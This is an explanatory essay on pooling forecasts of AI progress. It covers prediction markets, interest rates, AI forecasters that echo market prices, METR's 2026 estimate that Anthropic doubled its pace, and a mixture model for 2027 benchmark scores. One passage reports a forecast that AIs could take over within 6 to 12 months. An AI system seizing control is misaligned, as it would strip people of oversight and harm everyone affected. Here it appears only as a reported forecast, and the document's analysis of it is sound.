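People can profit in a market from knowing something others don't, including things they would never disclose in a survey. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. Prices also respond immediately to public news, though perhaps too strongly. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, traders put the chance of a declared pandemic at 19%, then lowered it to 5% after the initial shock.

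Many AI questions attract too little money for this to work well. A contract on whether an AI would win gold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad had 99 traders and about $6,000 in total trades, according to the data site Struct. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed $1.82 of trading in one day and $2,600 of open orders, so one person could have moved the price with little money. Forecasts on related questions can also contradict each other. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, lists an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040.

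The displayed probability also does not show the gap between buying and selling prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 7% for a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. Buying "Yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "No" cost 96.8 cents, so anyone who thought the probability was between 3.2% and 11.1% could not expect to profit from buying either.

On long questions, the cost of tying up money has a similar effect. Let d be today's value of a dollar paid when the question closes. A trader who believes the probability is p will pay at most pd for "Yes" and (1 − p)d for "No". The trader therefore does nothing while the price of "Yes" is between

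pd and 1 − (1 − p)d.

If traders can earn 4% interest elsewhere and the platform pays nothing on stakes, a trader who thinks an event is 80% likely has no financial reason to trade on a one-year question priced between 77 and 81 cents. On an eight-year question, that range is 58 to 85 cents. A price for 2035 can therefore be 20 points too low without anyone having a financial reason to correct it.

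### Three answers to one Olympiad

The 2025 Olympiad shows how much depends on a question's wording. On Manifold, traders used play money to bet on whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score under the human time limits. The price of that question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, was 51% by 24 May 2025, 44% by 1 July and 38% by 9 July. OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July, as Willison (2025) recorded that day, and Google followed two days later.

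The final price has a Brier score of 0.38, against 0.24 for the price in May. Traders had plenty of time to update, but they moved in the wrong direction. They could hardly have known about OpenAI's result, which surprised even many people at the company, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison. But Google had publicly announced in May, as Epoch AI pointed out, that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. The market still did far better than the forecasters of 2022, who had given the event less than 10%, but traders had three more years of evidence.

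A second question, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved "No" on 29 July because it required a system that some outsiders could already use. A third contract, on Polymarket, required one of two official AI challenges to confirm a win. It had 929 traders and $1 million in volume, but in its last trades "Yes" cost 0.1 cents, according to Struct. That price may have been a good forecast of the contract's payout, but pooling it with other forecasts as the probability that an AI would reach gold-level mathematics would have been a serious mistake.

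Questions about the Millennium Prize Problems have the same difficulty:

| Question | Forecast | Additional condition |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: date when AI solves one | Median December 2033 in January 2025, December 2035 in June 2026 | AI works independently and the proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Manifold: AI solves one before 2030 | 31% by 12 July 2025 | A single AI system and a formally accepted proof |
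| Manifold: AI solves one before 2035 | 50% by February 2026 | No human supplies any part of the solution |

In September 2026, three months after the later Metaculus forecast, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Neither event necessarily meets the conditions in the table, so we can't simply score these forecasts as wrong. But the strict wording doesn't explain why the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved two years further into the future as the breakthroughs approached. The small sample, which grew only from 14 forecasters to 17, may be part of the reason. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,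 quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis.

Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* describes a contract that pays only after an official award, and generally only for a positive proof rather than a counterexample. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it awards the prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's solution is a case in which the equations break down, so even an award might start a dispute over the payout. Before pooling such a contract's price with other forecasts, a forecaster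 has to estimate separately how likely the contract is to pay if the event happens.

### What interest rates could reveal

Bond markets are much larger than any prediction market, so neither thin trading nor a badly worded contract is a problem. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest model,

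real rate = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g the expected growth of consumption, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, and one more point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one.

Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In an earlier version of the argument, they observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either investors thought transformative AI unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

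However, the level of interest rates is an imprecise measure of what investors expect from AI. Suppose investors give a probability q that within 30 years AI will make an extra dollar almost worthless, through abundance or extinction. A 30-year bond has value only in the remaining cases, which raises its yearly yield by about (1 − q)^(−1/30) − 1. That is 2.3 percentage points if q is 50%, but only 0.7 if q is 20%. Inflation risk, government debt and demand for safe assets could easily hide a difference of that size.

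Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also disputes the theory, arguing that growth can take different forms. If growth brought valuable new goods, such as treatments that greatly extend life, people might want to save more for them. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca have opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to own a share of AI's future earnings, which raises interest rates to 10–16%. The financial news site Blockworks reports that in his second model, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

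### Bond yields around model releases

Studying how interest rates change around AI news avoids having to explain their overall level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, compared US government bond yields before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each year as the real set. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the p-value was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 0.13 for a window of 30.

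They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier, but not around the other 13. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the simple prediction that faster progress raises rates.

In the formula above, the average fall in yields corresponds to a drop of 0.049 points in expected yearly consumption growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance. But yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic about growth, because AI's gains might go to wealthy households that save most of them, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

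The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed models, rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, and hardly changed when he pooled the two groups. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He also noted that the original effects are implausibly large when added up, since the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%.

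Neither approach can derive a date for AGI from yields. Low interest rates could mean that AGI is far off, that investors are mistaken or that the theory is wrong, and high rates could come from hopes of growth or fear of extinction. The event study shows that investors may be reacting to something about AI, but it doesn't show what they now believe. It also uses Metaculus to separate good news from bad, so it is not an independent check on Metaculus.

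Company investment reflects the expectations of the same companies whose announcements the other forecasters read, so it is not fully independent of their forecasts. It does show how much those companies have at stake. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital goods in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. For now, asset prices are more useful for questioning a pooled forecast than as inputs to it.

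### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can forecast any question within minutes, even those with no market. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, takes half its questions from data series, such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The difference between the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. This system was also the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

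Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. An earlier post by the company, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a superforecaster's warning that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. The institute had itself listed the old human forecasts as a limitation and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

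For pooling, the most important objection is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a separate Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations listed market prices among its main sources.

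*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a participant would do by just submitting the price. The scores below use ForecastBench's index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts.

| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, price shown | 68.1 |
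| The shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from the same models answering the same questions. The models barely beat a coin toss without the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts, but they still did worse than they would have by copying it. Nearly all their skill on these questions therefore came from the market.

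Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the due date, ten days newer than the price participants saw. Even so, 75% of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

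The comparison with hidden prices covers only ForecastBench's own runs. Cassi AI's system searches for news and combines several models, so it may have much more information than the models in those runs. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems. On 99 questions, a team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best AI systems by only 1.25 points, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1.3% more probability on average (p = 0.25). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. AI systems can therefore forecast well without copying those experts, though they could still have found public prices on related questions.

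Their skill has been less useful for forecasting AI progress itself. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Hiding market prices might not have fixed this, since an AI system can learn the old trend from the same articles as everyone else.

### How five forecasts become one

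Suppose a pool contains a market price, a community forecast that largely follows it, and forecasts from three AI systems that read both. All five typically have errors of the same size. The market's and the community's errors have a correlation of 0.8, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.9, about what you would get if each AI system averaged the first two forecasts and added a small error of its own. By the effective-number formula, the five are equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasts.

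Suppose someone places a large order in a thin market and pushes the price from 20% to 40%, without knowing anything new. The community and the AI systems follow, so all five forecasts are now 40%. Averaging them gives a pooled forecast of 40%, which repeats the market's mistake. Treating the five increases as separate evidence produces a much larger error, because each one multiplies the odds by 2.67, and together they would raise a 20% chance to 97%.

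Double counting also gives too little weight to the sources that really are different. Suppose the market gives 20%, the community 22% and the AI systems 19%, 21% and 23%, while a model based on other evidence gives 60%. Weighting all six equally gives 27.5%. Treating the first five as one group, as with models that share an assumption, and averaging that group equally with the model gives 40.5%. Grouping corrects only the double counting, so the market's group can still receive more weight if the market has a better record than the model on similar questions.

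### Testing for dependence before assigning weights

A high correlation between two sets of forecasts does not prove that one copied the other. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any two competent forecasters will agree on most of those. The following tests are more informative:

- **Hide the price.** Run the AI system with and without it, and block searches that would find it. If the system says 50% without the price and 23% after seeing a price of 20%, it has moved 87% of the way in log odds. The blind forecast is the one to pool.
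- **Compare changes over time.** If a community forecast repeatedly moves a few days after the market, with no news in between, it is probably following. Simultaneous moves are harder to interpret, because both may be reacting to the same announcement.
- **Measure what a source adds.** On resolved questions, check whether mixing the source with the market price gives a better Brier score than the price alone. A copier adds nothing, however good its own score is.
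- **Read the explanations.** They often name the price or survey a forecaster started from, though a missing reference doesn't show that the forecaster never saw it.

These tests need questions that have resolved or are at least active, and there are few of these about AI milestones. Until there are more, it is safer to group a source with the market unless there is evidence that its forecast was made separately.

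Blind forecasts can then form their own group. If the three AI systems average 35% without seeing the price, the pool in the example has three groups, at 21%, 35% and 60%, which average 39%. But the AI systems may have relied on the same trend line as the 60% model, and averaging those two groups first gives 34%. The choice of grouping therefore changes the result by about five points, less than the error from counting the market five times. Metaculus found that the accuracy of its AI teams stopped improving at around ten members and then declined, as weaker systems joined and, probably, repeated the others' mistakes.

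## November 2026: pooling forecasts while the pace may have doubled

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had brought forward their dates for superhuman AI. Anyone pooling their forecasts had to judge whether a second trend break had followed the one in 2024, and how much evidence there was for it, since most of the revisions relied on one report about one company.

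### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

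The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

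METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

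Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anyone pooling forecasts can therefore use the published AECI estimate as data, but has to treat METR's overall figure of two as an expert judgement.

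METR also disclosed reasons for caution about its own position. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), draws on the same access, so it isn't independent confirmation. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

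### What forecasters had expected

Few forecasters had expected this much acceleration so soon. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by November. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

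In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey that asked about an even larger acceleration, a tripling of the pace. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

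The November report does not settle that question. The pace has to average three times the old one over two years, so if it is twice the old pace in one year, it must be four times the old pace in the other. METR's two estimates also measure different things against different baselines. The pilot compared future growth in effective compute with the whole industry's growth in 2018–2024, while the Anthropic study compared one company's benchmark scores with its own scores from 2024 and 2025.

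The pilot is more useful for showing which evidence would bring the two groups together. When the forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Neither group thought that success on day-long research tasks would be very informative. But the groups disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close that gap. With only 18 participants, one or two different answers could have changed any of these medians considerably.

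### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after METR's report. The project forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In the update, all of the forecasters expect it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call METR's report the biggest source of the change.

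The group used several methods, but the inputs overlap heavily.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extra research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Recent speed-up and staff self-reports |
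| Trend in the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | Anthropic's published data |
| Exponential growth in how much AI speeds up staff | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |

The group converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is close to 2^0.8. If METR's estimate is too high, the first date is too early, and the second and third probably are too. The last two methods don't depend on METR's estimate, but they still extrapolate from what an AI company or its staff reported about AI's usefulness.

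Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew an even stronger conclusion from the same report. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on software improvements and training compute. If both had contributed equally and only software sped up, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra puts the range at roughly 2 to 3 times.
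2. Software improvements depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 12 times. METR gave those answers little weight because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack. The calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the equal-contribution example gives a software speed-up of 1.8 instead of 3 and a labour speed-up of 3.2 instead of 9 before the third step. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, acceleration causes further acceleration and leads to superintelligence within a year.

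Other forecasters predicted different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These forecasts can't be averaged directly, because Christiano gave a possibility rather than a median date, and a takeover need not happen at the same time as the arrival of the first superhuman researcher.

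The forecasters also influence one another. Christiano explained his views in a long interview with Patel. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. So their forecasts belong in a single group, and METR's estimate should enter the pool only once.

Mowshowitz adds that many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. If Mowshowitz is right, the sudden agreement in November shows when people started to trust Anthropic's figures, and there was less new evidence than the number of revisions suggests.

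### Did the frontier speed up, or did Anthropic catch up?

For a forecast of the best model from any company, the most important objection is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which points out that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was mainly at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores show no such break in 2024, but they show one of similar size in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, about twofold, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The frontier would then not have doubled its pace a second time, and AI's help with research would not be needed to explain Anthropic's progress.

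Epoch AI's scores give this only partial support. Anthropic's best public score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But OpenAI's record also seems to have sped up, even though the company had already had its reasoning break. It rose 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had reached 166 by September 2026, which implies about 17 points a year since October 2025, or roughly 1.3 times the earlier pace. An error of two or three points in either score would remove much of that increase.

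A second objection is that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it built a much larger model. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, had brought future gains forward at a rate that could not continue. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can support this reading, but the unreleased models make it harder to defend because their scores keep rising steeply after Mythos. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

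A jump and a faster slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph with a level shift at Mythos, which also fits the data quite well. The slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. dprkay also lists explanations that have little to do with AI doing research: Anthropic has hired many more researchers, benchmark designers and model developers respond to each other, and the error bars are wide enough that the change of slope could be noise. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR favoured a factor other than AI, but the company redacted the factor.

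### Three regimes for the end of 2027

The highest ECI score on 31 December 2027 makes a good test question, because Epoch AI will publish the answer and the predicted scores differ clearly between regimes. The starting point is 174, the score Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) dates that model's release to 17 November 2026, 1.12 years before the target date. The growth rates, error sizes and probabilities below are illustrative, though the evidence above limits the reasonable choices.

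| Regime | Growth, points a year | Central score, end of 2027 | Standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 7 | 181.8 | 3 | 15% |
| Trend since 2024 | 14 | 189.7 | 3 | 40% |
| Faster growth | 25 | 202.0 | 6 | 45% |

The rate for the faster-growth regime lies between two observed rates. The record ECI score rose about 21 points a year from October 2025 to November 2026, while dprkay reads the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year. The faster-growth rate is the least certain, so its regime has a larger standard deviation.

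To estimate the probability of faster growth, start from the rough prior of 10% a year for a doubling of the pace, which came from the history of AI and other technologies. Then ask how much more likely METR's result would be if growth had risen from 14 to 25 points, a factor of 1.79. Suppose METR's estimate m has a normally distributed error on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25. That is about wide enough to cover the range from 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices. The likelihood ratio is then

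exp{[(ln m)² − (ln m − ln 1.79)²] / (2 × 0.25²)}.

The ratio is 26 for m = 1.9, which raises the probability of faster growth from 10% to 74%, but only 1.5 for m = 1.4, which raises it to 15%. The answer depends mostly on whether Anthropic's own speed-up or the figure for all developers is the better guide to the frontier. The question is about the best model from any company, which favours the lower figure. But METR based its judgement partly on stronger evidence that it could not publish, and other companies may get similar help from AI. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45%.

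Progress could slow if some sources of growth run out. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued in early 2026 that progress would probably slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute. dprkay thinks doubling that share again may already be impossible. A company might also slow down on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A slowdown therefore gets 15%, and the 2024 trend gets the remaining 40%.

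The starting score may be the weakest input. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates its evaluation to 3 September. The starting score is eight points higher and came 75 days later, a pace of 39 points a year, which is faster than any of the regimes. Part of the rise may be due to luck or to the new method for calculating the index that Epoch AI introduced in November. The 14-point trend, extended from Claude Fable 5's score in June, would have reached only 168.7 by 17 November, about five points below the starting score. If those five points do not last, the central score for the trend regime is 184 rather than 190.

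### The pooled forecast

With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the mixture over these three regimes is

F(x) = 0.15 Φ((x − 181.8)/3) + 0.40 Φ((x − 189.7)/3) + 0.45 Φ((x − 202)/6).

At x = 192.4, the three terms are 0.150, 0.327 and 0.025, which add up to about 0.5, so the median is 192. The 10th percentile is 183 and the 90th is 207, so the 80% interval is 24 points wide. The trend regime alone would have given an interval from 186 to 194.

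The equal-weight average of the three point forecasts is (181.8 + 189.7 + 202.0)/3 = 191.2, almost the same as the mixture's median. This is a coincidence, because the average ignores the mixture's probabilities and would still be 191.2 if faster growth were nearly certain. The average also depends on how many people hold each view. If five forecasters answer, and three of them adopted the faster rate after reading METR's report, the average is 195.5, even though those three share one piece of evidence.

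Averaging the three regimes' quantiles with equal weights gives an interval of 186 to 196. But the mixture puts only 44% of its probability in that range, because low scores under a slowdown and high scores under faster growth fall outside it. Someone planning for very capable systems needs to know how likely high scores are. The mixture gives a 28% chance of a score above 200, compared with 0.03% for the trend regime alone.

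The next table shows how much the regime probabilities matter. The second row is for a reader who counts only METR's figure for all developers, and the third is for one who fully accepts its figure for Anthropic.

| Slowdown / trend / faster growth | Median | 80% interval | Chance of more than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 40% / 45% | 192 | 183–207 | 28% |
| 25% / 60% / 15% | 189 | 181–199 | 9% |
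| 5% / 20% / 75% | 199 | 187–209 | 47% |
| One third each | 190 | 180–205 | 21% |

The medians differ by ten points, or about nine months of progress on the 14-point trend. The chance of exceeding 200 varies about fivefold, so people who disagree about METR's report should state that probability as well as their median. None of these scores translates directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

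### Updating after one new release

Suppose, as an invented example, that the best score by 31 March 2027 is 183. By then, the slowdown regime predicts 176.6, the trend regime 179.1 and the faster regime 183.2. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was about six points wide, so one score has a standard deviation of about 2. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 3. Bayes' rule then gives

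new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−(score − prediction)² / (2 × 3²)).

The exponential terms are 0.10, 0.44 and 1.00. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.015, 0.175 and 0.449, which sum to 0.639. Dividing each product by that sum gives new probabilities of 2% for the slowdown, 27% for the trend and 70% for faster growth. The table compares this outcome with two others. It keeps the original projections for the end of 2027 and changes only their weights, so it treats each surprise as measurement error.

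| Best score by 31 March 2027 | Slowdown | Trend | Faster growth | Median, end of 2027 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | 2% | 27% | 70% | 199 | 188–208 |
| 178 | 22% | 61% | 17% | 189 | 181–201 |
| Still 174 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 184 | 179–192 |

If no company sets a new record, that is also evidence about the pace of progress. The last row uses the probability that the best new score falls below 174, which is 20% in a slowdown and 0.1% with faster growth. The forecaster should first check whether companies have stopped releasing their best models, because progress could then continue internally without raising the public record.

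A single release can also be a one-time jump, as Mythos may have been. If a larger model could add several points in any regime, the standard deviation should be higher. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, a score of 183 raises the probability of faster growth only from 45% to 55%. Two or three further releases would better distinguish a jump from a new slope. After several updates, one regime's probability may be close to zero. The fixed-share rule returns a small part of the weight each period, which would keep that regime available in case the pace changes again.
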